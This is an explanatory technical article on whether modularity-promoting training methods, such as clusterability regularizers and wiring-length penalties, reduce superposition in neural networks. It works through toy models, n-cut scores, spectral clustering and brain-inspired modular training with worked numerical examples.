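# Modularity-promoting training and its effect on superposition in neural networks

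## What do superposition and modularity mean, and why might one affect the other?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody decides in advance what a particular neuron will do, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out how it reaches its answers. This research is called interpretability.

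Modularity-promoting training pushes a network's neurons into groups, or modules, with few connections between them, in the hope that a researcher can understand each module alone. Clusterability regularizers do this by rewarding weights that stay inside a module. Wiring-length penalties give each neuron a position in space and penalize each weight according to the distance it spans. Block-structured weights leave out the connections between modules altogether. However, networks tend to represent more properties of the input than they have neurons by letting the representations overlap, which is called superposition. A module whose fifty neurons represent several hundred properties this way may be no easier to understand than the whole network.

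### Features as directions

In a layer of 100 neurons, each input produces a list of 100 activations, one per neuron. This list is a point in a 100-dimensional space called the activation space. The neuron basis is the coordinate system in which each axis is the activation of one neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge in an image or a clause about music in a text.

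*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in activation space. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and feature 2 has direction W₂, an input that contains them with strengths x₁ and x₂ produces the activation vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model, provide well-known evidence for this view, since the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes exceptions, including quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions at once.

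Sometimes a feature's direction coincides with a neuron's axis. For example, image classifiers contain neurons that fire for curves and little else. The nonlinear function encourages this alignment because it acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from all other directions. This function is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Even so, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, and Elhage and colleagues found that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

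### Five features in two dimensions

To see how a network could hold more features than it has dimensions, Elhage and colleagues built a model small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list to a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to read the original back:

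h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the small space. To reconstruct a feature's value, the model takes the dot product of h with that same direction, adds the feature's bias b and applies the ReLU. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

Substituting the first line into the second gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the squared lengths of the feature directions, and the off-diagonal entries are the dot products between different directions. If two directions are at right angles, their dot product is zero and neither feature affects the reading of the other. If they overlap, an active feature contributes to the reading of the other, and this error is called interference.

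With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model keeps depends on how often they are active. When they are active all the time, the model gives the two most important features a dimension each, at right angles, and drops the other three. When each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, the model keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each is absent from 90% of inputs, the model keeps all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

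Opposite pairs are the easiest case to follow. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features that are either on or off, stored in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first feature is on, h is 1. The reader for the first feature computes ReLU(h) = 1 and the reader for the second computes ReLU(−h) = 0, so both are right. The scheme fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and both readers output 0. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so the total expected error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected error of p. Sharing the number therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and a much lower one when p is small. A reader without the ReLU never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

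In the pentagon, some interference is positive, so the ReLU alone cannot remove it all. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, while directions farther apart have a dot product of about −0.81. When one feature is fully on, the ReLU sets the two negative errors to zero, but the two neighbouring features still falsely read 0.31. A bias of about −0.31 brings those readings to zero, but it also lowers the true reading by 0.31, so a faint feature can be lost. The trained models partly compensate by lengthening the feature directions.

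The trade-off is visible in the loss. For inputs in which a single feature is fully on, Elhage and colleagues derive

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum shrinks as the model represents more features. The right-hand sum is the cost of interference, and the ReLU makes that cost zero wherever the dot product plus the bias is negative. Take the ReLU away and every overlap costs something, positive or negative, so much so that it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions.

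Superposition depends on features being rarely active. Three features can share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, and the model can recover any one of them exactly when it is active alone. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so no decoding method can distinguish the result from an empty input.

Elhage and colleagues measure this crowding by the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets. They define the dimensionality of feature i as ‖Wᵢ‖² divided by the sum, over all features j including i itself, of (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)², where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a feature at a corner of the pentagon scores 2/5. How far these numbers carry over to large networks is an open question. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy model that "it's very unclear what to generalize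 to real networks".

### Overlapping features and tilted features

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as a simple example from Shi and colleagues shows. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers each one perfectly. In the pentagon, no rotation can give each feature its own neuron, because there are five directions and only two axes.

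Polysemantic neurons can appear even when a layer has more than enough neurons for its features. Random starting weights may put several features on the same neuron, and training may then keep them there. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause.

This matters for modular training because clusterability regularizers and wiring-length penalties act on the weights of individual neurons, and so on the neuron basis. Such a method could rotate features towards the neuron axes without changing how much they overlap. Neurons would become easier to label, and a researcher who counted polysemantic neurons before and after might wrongly conclude that superposition had decreased. Terminology adds to the confusion, since *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) uses "more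 monosemantic" as shorthand for "less superposition", though it acknowledges that neurons can still be polysemantic when features are orthogonal.

### Two meanings of "modular"

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) describes a module as a set of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. The paper treats the network as a graph in which neurons are nodes and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. This kind of modularity, called structural modularity, depends only on the weights, not on the data, activations or outputs. It is measured with a clusterability score, although different papers compute that score with different formulas.

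Functional specialization means that different modules do different jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that structural modularity does not guarantee it. They trained pairs of small recurrent modules on a task that involved recognizing two digits, one shown to each module, and varied the number of connections between the modules. Even networks that were highly modular by a standard structural measure specialized only weakly. Specialization rose sharply only when almost no connections remained.

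Researchers cannot tell what a module does from the weights alone, so they need other tests. In ablation, they set a module's activations to zero and see which abilities the network loses. The most convincing result is a double dissociation, in which removing module A harms performance on task 1 but not task 2, and removing module B harms performance on task 2 but not task 1. In probing, researchers train a small extra network to predict some property of the input from one module's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the original network uses it.

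Neither test counts features or measures their overlap. Researchers often do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. The dictionary can hold more features than there are neurons, so an SAE can in principle find features in superposition. Its output is an estimate, and Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE may score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one real feature into several.

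### Why modules might help, and why they might not

Researchers have long hoped that modularity would make neural networks easier to understand. Filan and colleagues point out that one can understand a modular system by inspecting each part and combining the findings. *Seeing is Believing* (2023), which introduced a wiring-length penalty for neural networks, suggests that networks may be much easier to interpret if they break down into smaller modules. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) hope that modules will take on different sub-skills, and they name superposition as one of the obstacles to studying large models.

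Modularity might reduce superposition because features confined to different modules don't share neurons. Suppose feature A is active only on neurons 1 to 50 and feature B only on neurons 51 to 100. The dot product of their directions is zero whatever their components are, so the two cannot interfere. If every feature stays inside one module, there is no interference between modules. Each module may also have fewer features to store if it needs only those for its own task.

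But the ratio of features to neurons may not change. A layer that represents 300 features with 100 neurons has three features per neuron. Splitting it into two modules of 50 neurons, each with 150 features, leaves that ratio the same. In the toy model, overlap is worthwhile because features are rare and outnumber the neurons, and a penalty on connections between modules changes neither condition.

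A structural modularity score can go from its best value to a poor one, or back again, without any change in superposition. Suppose the toy model has ten features and four neurons, with five features arranged as a pentagon on neurons 1 and 2 and the other five as a pentagon on neurons 3 and 4. No feature connects to both pairs, so the weights are perfectly modular, yet each feature still has only two fifths of a dimension. Rotating the four-dimensional space so that each feature spreads over all four neurons removes the modules from the weights but leaves the dot products between features, and therefore the superposition, unchanged. The outputs also stay the same, because the toy model has no nonlinearity on its hidden layer.

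Elhage and colleagues found that the features in toy models often form mutually perpendicular blocks, even without modular training. Features interfere only with others in the same block. A modularity penalty might do little more than align such blocks with groups of neurons.

In the same experiments, the toy model tended to store features that often occur together at right angles, since they would otherwise interfere more often. In one run, it stored two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, where the features of a set always appeared together. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was between the sets. Giving each set its own module of five neurons would force ten simultaneously active features into five dimensions, where a linear compression cannot preserve them all. If real sub-skills rely on features that occur together, grouping by sub-skill could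 make the crowding more harmful and reduce performance, though this extrapolates far from a toy model.

### Three possible outcomes

The best outcome would be less superposition, with fewer features sharing each dimension. Chaudhari and colleagues saw this in a toy mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to a few of several small networks. With the total number of parameters fixed, these models represented fewer features per dimension than a single dense network, and the ratio fell as the number of experts grew. Their reconstruction error was also higher, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Part of the drop in superposition came from representing fewer features in total, so such a drop is good only if the network didn't need the features it lost.

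Alternatively, superposition could move inside the modules, so that overlaps between modules disappear while those within them remain or grow. Another of the mixture-of-experts models, for example, represented eight features in six dimensions, divided evenly among three experts. Features in different experts did not interfere with each other, but some features within the same expert did. A researcher would have smaller pieces to study, but each would still contain superposition.

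It is also possible that a single feature's direction runs through neurons in several modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for a double dissociation between two unrelated tasks in a recurrent network trained without any pressure towards modularity. Dividing the network by neurons gave a separation score of 0.08 at best. Rotating the activation space raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 0.47. The two functions were separable, but along directions that span multiple neurons. If features in a modularly trained network behave in the same way, switching off one module would damage many of them without cleanly removing any.

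## How do clusterability regularizers work, and do they make networks clusterable?

A clusterability regularizer is an extra term in the training loss that falls as the weights divide more cleanly into modules. Training then reduces both the error on the task and the connections between modules. This requires a clusterability score with a usable gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in any weight on the score. Filan and colleagues derived such a score from the eigenvalues of a matrix, and the modules form during training. Golechha and colleagues used a simpler method, assigning neurons to modules before training and rewarding weights inside the modules.

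### Scoring a division of the network

Filan and colleagues mostly studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. They represent an MLP as a graph whose nodes are the neurons, including the inputs and outputs, and whose link strengths are the absolute values of the weights. The graph leaves out the biases, which are constants added to each neuron's weighted sum of inputs. For convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are channels, each of which holds the output of one filter. The strength of a link between two channels is the sum of the absolute weights in the part of the filter that joins them.

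A neuron's degree is the total strength of its links, and the volume of a group is the sum of its neurons' degrees. For a division into k groups X₁, …, Xₖ, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the links between group i and the rest of the network. Each term is the fraction of a group's link strength that leaves the group. The n-cut is therefore 0 when the groups have no links between them, and it can never exceed k. Dividing by the volume rules out a cheap trick, which is to split off a single neuron with weak links. All of that neuron's links leave its group, so its term is 1, the worst possible value.

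For example, a single layer with four inputs and four outputs can be divided into two groups of two inputs and two outputs each. If every weight inside a group is 2 and every weight between groups is 1, each neuron has a degree of 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, and each group has a volume of 4 × 6 = 24. Eight weights of 1 connect the groups, so the n-cut is 8/24 + 8/24, or about 0.67. If all the weights were equal, the n-cut would be 1.

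Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering. This method starts from the graph Laplacian L = D − A, where A is the matrix of link strengths and D is a diagonal matrix of degrees. Multiplying L by D⁻¹ gives the normalized Laplacian. The method then finds the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) Each eigenvector contains one number per neuron, so together they give every neuron k coordinates. Strongly linked neurons tend to get similar coordinates, and the k-means algorithm groups neurons whose coordinates are close.

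Most experiments used k = 12. MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 before training. Dividing by 12 shows that about 86% of a typical group's link strength went to neurons outside the group. Changing k made little difference to the paper's conclusions except at k = 2, where none of the networks tested was significantly clusterable.

### Absolute and relative clusterability

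A network can have a low n-cut because of where its large weights are or because it has few of them. If most weights are close to zero, weakly linked groups are easy to find even when the large weights are placed randomly. Filan and colleagues separate the two explanations by shuffling the weights within each layer 50 times and clustering each shuffled copy. They call a fall in the n-cut an increase in absolute clusterability, and they call a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies.

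Ordinary training makes networks slightly clusterable. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the four-layer MLPs ended training with an average n-cut of 10.02, against 10.17 for their shuffled copies. Pruning, which set the smallest 90% of the weights to zero, lowered these figures to 8.88 and 9.18. Each of the five networks scored lower than all of its shuffled copies, both before and after pruning. The difference is reliable but small, and even after pruning, about 74% of a typical group's link strength went to other groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, describes similar networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

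Training seems to make networks clusterable only when they learn the task. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks failed to learn the labels and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 such images, the networks could memorize the labels, and all ten networks trained without dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) were relatively clusterable.

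Comparisons with shuffled copies can mislead when a few weights dominate. Pruned MNIST networks trained with L₁ regularization, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. Filan and colleagues sometimes found near-zero n-cuts in networks trained with a related penalty, because small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. Randomly shuffling a few large weights may isolate small groups in a similar way. In a trained network, those weights have to carry signals from input to output, which probably keeps more of the neurons connected.

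Measured clusterability also depends on how the weights are shuffled. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) measured the difference in n-cut between shuffled and original weights in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Pruning 70% of the weights raised this gap from 0.27 to 0.54. When Zhang kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights, the pruned network's gap was only 0.33, so much of the added structure was in the pattern of removed weights.

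### Why a small eigenvalue means separate groups

Spectral clustering ends by sorting neurons into groups, and this step has no useful gradient. The eigenvalues do have one, so Filan and colleagues penalize them instead. To see how eigenvalues relate to groups, give each neuron i a number fᵢ and compute

Σ aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² / Σ dᵢfᵢ²

where the upper sum runs over all links, aᵢⱼ is the strength of a link and dᵢ is a neuron's degree. A link adds to the upper sum only if the neurons at its ends have different numbers. The eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian are the values of this ratio at its eigenvectors. The smallest is always 0, because giving every neuron the same number makes the upper sum vanish.

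Now suppose the network consists of k groups with no links between them. Giving 1 to every neuron in one group and 0 to all the others also makes the upper sum 0, and there are k ways to do this, one for each group. The Laplacian therefore has exactly k eigenvalues equal to 0 (von Luxburg, *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, 2007). If weak links join the groups, the upper sum is small instead of zero, and the first k eigenvalues are small too.

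The reverse also holds approximately. Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, proved that

λₖ/2 ≤ ρ(k) ≤ O(k²)√λₖ

Here λₖ is the k-th smallest eigenvalue, and ρ(k) is the smallest fraction of its link strength that the leakiest group can lose, across all choices of k non-overlapping groups. A very small λₖ therefore guarantees that k groups with little leakage exist. The guarantee is loose for moderate eigenvalues, since the square root of a small number is much larger than the number, and the factor k² increases the bound further.

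In the eight-neuron example, the second eigenvalue and the n-cut are both 2/3. Both fall to about 0.1 if the weights between groups shrink from 1 to 0.1, and both reach 0 when those weights are 0.

### The gradient, and a loophole

For a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues, the derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to the matrix is uuᵀ, where u is the corresponding eigenvector scaled to length one. The normalized Laplacian isn't symmetric, but D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2) is, and it has the same eigenvalues. Filan and colleagues use the chain rule to get from this matrix to the individual weights. For a link of strength a between neurons i and j, the result simplifies to

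∂λ/∂a = (fᵢ − fⱼ)² − λ(fᵢ² + fⱼ²)

where fᵢ is the neuron's entry in u divided by the square root of its degree. Because a is the absolute value of a weight, one multiplies by the weight's sign to get the derivative with respect to the weight itself.

Training weakens the link between two neurons if their values of f are very different, because the derivative is positive, and strengthens it if their values are the same, because only the negative term remains. In the eight-neuron example, the derivative of the second eigenvalue is 1/18 for each link between groups and −1/36 for each link within a group. The penalty therefore reinforces the division already present in the eigenvector, and nobody has to choose the groups.

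Training can lower this penalty without making a ReLU network more modular. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But it changes the graph, and such rescaling can push weights towards zero in places where it would be convenient to cut the graph. Filan and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the network after every training step so that each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias together have a norm of √2.

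### What the eigenvalue penalty achieved

Filan and colleagues tested the regularizer on MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. They trained ten networks with the second, third and fourth eigenvalues added to the loss at a weight of 0.1, and ten without this penalty. They used small networks because computing eigenvalues was slow, though they attribute most of the slowness to a coding problem they discovered just before publication. The table gives averages over each set of ten networks, and lower n-cuts mean more clusterable networks.

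| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruning | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks scoring lower than all 50 shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 |

The penalty clearly increased absolute clusterability. Without pruning, however, the regularized networks had a higher n-cut than their own shuffled copies, so randomly rearranging the same weights would have given better clusters. The paper describes the regularized networks as more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, but its figures support the relative claim only after pruning.

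Without pruning, the penalty seems to have worked mainly by changing the sizes of the weights, since the n-cut fell by 1.90 in the shuffled copies but by only 1.09 in the networks themselves. The choice of eigenvalues may also have contributed, because penalizing the first four favours a division into four groups, while the n-cut measures a division into twelve. A network with four well-separated parts isn't necessarily easy to split further.

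With pruning, the arrangement of the weights did improve. The average gap between the networks and their shuffled copies grew from 0.32 to 0.80. But an n-cut of 5.51 means that about 46% of a typical group's link strength still connected it to other groups, so the groups were far from being modules that a researcher could study separately. Pruning alone lowered the n-cut by 2.91, far more than the penalty alone did.

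### Starting with clusters

Filan and colleagues also tried building clusters into the starting weights and then training as usual. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of c tags. They then multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). This keeps the average absolute weight in a layer the same.

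The MLP experiments used c = 10 and β = 0.6, which multiplies the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About one connection in ten is of this kind, so these connections' share of the weight between hidden layers rises from about 10% to about 46%. The resulting four-layer MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 8.72 after training and 5.75 after pruning, compared with 10.02 and 8.88 for networks with ordinary starting weights.

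Their shuffled copies had n-cuts of 10.07 and 9.20, close to the values for ordinary networks. Unlike the eigenvalue penalty, this method improved the arrangement of the weights and hardly changed how clusterable they were when shuffled. Each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies, before and after pruning. The researchers had planted the clusters, so the result mainly shows that ordinary training doesn't erase them. The method also takes little compute because it acts only once and needs no eigenvalues.

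Starting with clustered weights had little effect on the clusterability of CNNs. On MNIST, small CNNs initialized this way had an average n-cut of 10.53, compared with 10.69 for ordinary ones. After pruning, their average was 10.15, and none of the five networks scored lower than all of its shuffled copies. The same was true of the larger CNNs that Filan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. However, the initialization was also less strongly clustered for the CNNs. Filan and colleagues used β = 0.8, which puts only about 28% of the weight between tagged layers on connections within a tag. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference in effect comes from the architecture.

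### Rewarding weights inside preassigned clusters

Golechha and colleagues avoid both the search for groups and the eigenvalues. They divide the inputs and outputs of a layer into k clusters each and pair them up, so that input cluster 1 and output cluster 1 form a module, and so on. Their clusterability score is

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over weights inside a module) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all weights)

A value of 1 means no weights run between modules. In the eight-neuron example, the eight inside weights of 2 contribute 32 and the eight cross weights of 1 contribute 8, so C = 32/40 = 0.8. A random matrix scores about 0.5 because half of its connections lie inside the two modules. With k equal clusters, it scores about 1/k.

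Training has four steps:

1. Train the network on the task alone for t steps. The results did not depend on t, so for most experiments Golechha and colleagues set it to zero.
2. Divide the neurons of each chosen layer into k equal clusters, usually four, by taking consecutive blocks of neurons.
3. Combine the task loss with the clusterability term, multiplied by a coefficient λ.
4. Continue training on the combined loss.

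Arbitrary clusters can work because the neurons in a hidden layer have no specialized functions before training, so they are interchangeable. Golechha and colleagues also tried spectral clustering, using either the weights or gradient similarity. Gradient similarity gave slightly better clusters at the start, but the advantage disappeared during training.

The paper gives λ as 40 in its description of the method and as 20 in its list of settings. Either value makes the term very large compared with the task loss. With four clusters, raising C from 0.25 to 1 changes the loss by 30 when λ is 40, or by 15 when it is 20, whereas a classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a task loss of only about 2.3. This may be why the results were stable across different values of λ.

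The paper also gives the combined loss with both signs, as the task loss minus λ times the clusterability term and as the task loss plus λ times it. If the term is C itself, only the minus sign is correct, because training minimizes the loss, and adding C would drive weights out of the modules. The plus sign may come from an earlier paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), which added a regularizer called an "enmeshment loss" to the task loss. Although that name suggests a measure of entanglement, the formula was also the share of weight inside modules. It used raw weights instead of squares, so positive and negative weights could cancel. Since the trained networks reached a score of 0.99, the training must have maximized the share.

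C is low in ordinary networks. It was about 0.6 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 when Golechha and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide a layer into two clusters. Even this small excess over 0.5 may be partly an artefact, because C, unlike the n-cut, is biased towards unequal clusters. A random matrix with 72% of its inputs and outputs in one cluster and 28% in the other would also score about 0.6. The equal clusters used in training avoid this problem.

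Training on C greatly increases clusterability. Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add numbers modulo 113. It solved the task with every component fully clusterable. They also fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small language model, for two passes through the training data, which raised its score from 0.60 to 0.98 with two clusters and from 0.24 to 0.97 with four. In GPT-2 small, the score that a layer could reach without hurting performance varied by layer.

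These scores look much better than the n-cuts of Filan and colleagues, but part of the difference comes from squaring the weights. Suppose a layer has four equal clusters, with every weight inside a cluster equal to 1 and every weight between clusters equal to 0.11. C is then about 0.96, even though the weights between clusters are three times as numerous and make up about 25% of the total absolute weight. The n-cut would be about 1, compared with 3 if all the weights were equal. A score of 0.97 therefore doesn't guarantee that the modules hardly interact, because many weak connections can add up. Fully clusterable layers, such as those of the modular addition network, don't have this problem.

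Rescaling weights can also raise C without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives input only from its own module but sends output to several. Multiplying its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number greater than 1 raises C in both layers. The training steps that Golechha and colleagues list don't correct for this.

### What the scores leave out

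Both scores measure structural modularity, so they don't take inputs, biases or activations into account. A ReLU neuron with a large negative bias can output zero for every input, yet its weights count as much as those of any other neuron. A small weight between modules can still carry a strong signal if the neuron sending it has large activations. Two modules with no connections between them can also compute the same thing from the same input.

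Some regularizers do take activations into account. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) starts from noise that depends on how active each neuron is and derives penalties on the products of weights and activations. A connection is therefore penalized more if the neuron it comes from is often active. The paper's analysis suggests that penalizing only the squared weights would not produce modules effectively. But a penalty on neuron activations still acts on the neuron basis.

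Modular addition illustrates the difference between neurons and features. Small transformers often solve this task by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies, and a natural division would give each frequency its own module. A network can score C = 1 without being divided this way, since several frequencies could share a module or one frequency could appear in all of them. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) looked for modules among computed directions in activation space instead of among neurons. In one network the modules mostly separated the frequencies, but only after they adjusted a setting, and the method did not work reliably across networks. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which proposed the underlying approach, reports that the resulting directions were also much less useful in language models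 than in toy models.

A network can get a better score without becoming simpler in other ways. In the vision transformer that Zhang pruned, the weights became more modular, but sparse autoencoder features became worse at distinguishing between classes, and the sets of nodes that the network needed to recognize a class did not shrink.

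## How do wiring-length penalties make a network modular?

A wiring-length penalty discourages long connections rather than rewarding modules directly, as clusterability regularizers do. Modules appear if the network can perform a task with the smallest penalty by handling each part of it with a group of neighbouring neurons.

The idea comes from neuroscience. Long nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals, so brains benefit from short ones. According to *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), neuroscientists since Ramón y Cajal in 1899 have suspected that the pressure to keep fibres short makes brains modular as a side effect.

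### Early tests

In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) simulated learning networks that favoured short connections. The networks tended to split tasks into subtasks, and their units exchanged signals with small local regions. Clune and colleagues note that a later study using other learning algorithms did not reproduce the modularity.

Clune and colleagues evolved networks instead of training them. Each network took eight pixels as input and had to output whether the left half and the right half both contained an object. In some runs, selection favored accuracy alone. In others, it also favored a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Before computing this cost, the researchers positioned the hidden neurons to minimize it.

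After 25,000 generations, the connection penalty had raised the median modularity score from 0.18 to 0.42. This score, Q, compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. The most modular division of the network put the left and right pixels in different modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it.

Connection length may not have been the important factor, however. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results, and so did randomizing the positions of the inputs. The penalty also raised modularity on a task that required information from all eight pixels. A higher modularity score therefore doesn't show that the modules correspond to separate parts of a task.

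In *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria (2006) obtained modules by limiting the number of connections, without giving neurons positions. The evolved networks had to recognize a pattern and report its location. With unlimited connections, the two tasks shared all the hidden neurons. As Bullinaria allowed fewer connections, fewer neurons served both tasks, and almost none did when the networks had half of the possible connections or fewer. Another pair of tasks produced separate modules at every level of connectivity, so the effect depends on the tasks as well as the constraint.

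### How brain-inspired modular training works

*Seeing is Believing*, by Liu, Gan and Tegmark, adapted the idea to ordinary gradient-based training with a method called brain-inspired modular training (BIMT). In a fully connected network, exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes neither what the network computes nor the usual penalties on its weights, so ordinary training doesn't favor placing related neurons side by side. BIMT breaks this symmetry by giving each neuron a position.

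BIMT spaces the neurons of each layer evenly along a line of length A and stacks the layers a distance y\* apart. The length d of a connection is the horizontal gap between its two neurons plus y\*. (The paper includes A in both the positions and the distance formula, which would count it twice.) The training loss is

loss = prediction loss + λ(Σ d|w| + Σ y\*|b|)

where the first sum runs over all weights w and the second over all biases b. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, while A sets how much more a long connection costs than a short one. If A is zero, all connections have the same length and only ordinary L₁ regularization remains.

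The penalty pulls each weight towards zero with a constant force of λd. A weight can stay away from zero only if the prediction loss pulls back equally hard, so a connection that is ten times as long has to reduce that loss ten times as much for the same small increase in the weight's size. For fitting formulas, Liu, Gan and Tegmark set A to 2 and y\* to 0.1, which penalises a connection across the full width of a layer about 21 times as heavily as a vertical one. For modular addition they set y\* to 0.5, which lowers the ratio to about 5.

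They also varied λ during training. In the formula experiments, it was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. The strong middle phase removes connections, and the weaker final phase lets the network recover some accuracy.

The other part of BIMT is swapping neurons. Every 200 steps, the algorithm ranks the neurons in each layer by the sum of their absolute incoming and outgoing weights. It then swaps each of the highest-ranked neurons with whichever neuron in the same layer reduces the wiring-length penalty most, if any swap reduces it. Inputs and outputs can usually be swapped too, so inputs that belong to the same part of a task tend to end up next to each other.

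### The effect of one swap

An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and uses the settings for formulas. Neighbouring neurons are 1 apart, so a vertical connection has length 0.1 and a diagonal one has length 1.1. Input 1 connects to hidden neuron 2 with a weight of 3, and hidden neuron 2 connects to output 1 with a weight of 2. Input 2 connects to hidden neuron 1, which connects to output 2, both with a weight of 1. There are no other connections and no biases.

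All four connections are diagonal, so the wiring cost is

1.1 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 7.7

Exchanging the hidden neurons makes every connection vertical, and the cost falls to

0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.7

The outputs don't change, because each signal still passes through the same weights. With plain L₁ regularization, both layouts would cost the same.

Gradient descent would have to reach the better layout by changing the weights gradually. If it moved every weight along a straight line to its new value, then halfway there both hidden neurons would compute the same mixture, 1.5 times input 1 plus 0.5 times input 2, and the network could no longer recover the two inputs separately. The wiring penalty would fall to 4.2, but the prediction loss would rise sharply. If the neurons are linear, every continuous path has this problem. The exchange changes the sign of the determinant of the 2 × 2 matrix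 of input weights, so the determinant must pass through zero, where the hidden neurons lose information about the inputs.

A larger network has spare neurons, so a copy of a badly placed neuron could grow in a better position while the original shrinks. The penalty makes this hard to start. In a ReLU network, a copy whose incoming and outgoing weights both have a small size ε contributes a signal proportional to ε², but its wiring penalty is proportional to ε. At first, the copy therefore adds more to the loss than it removes. Swapping the positions of two neurons avoids this problem because no copy has to grow from small weights.

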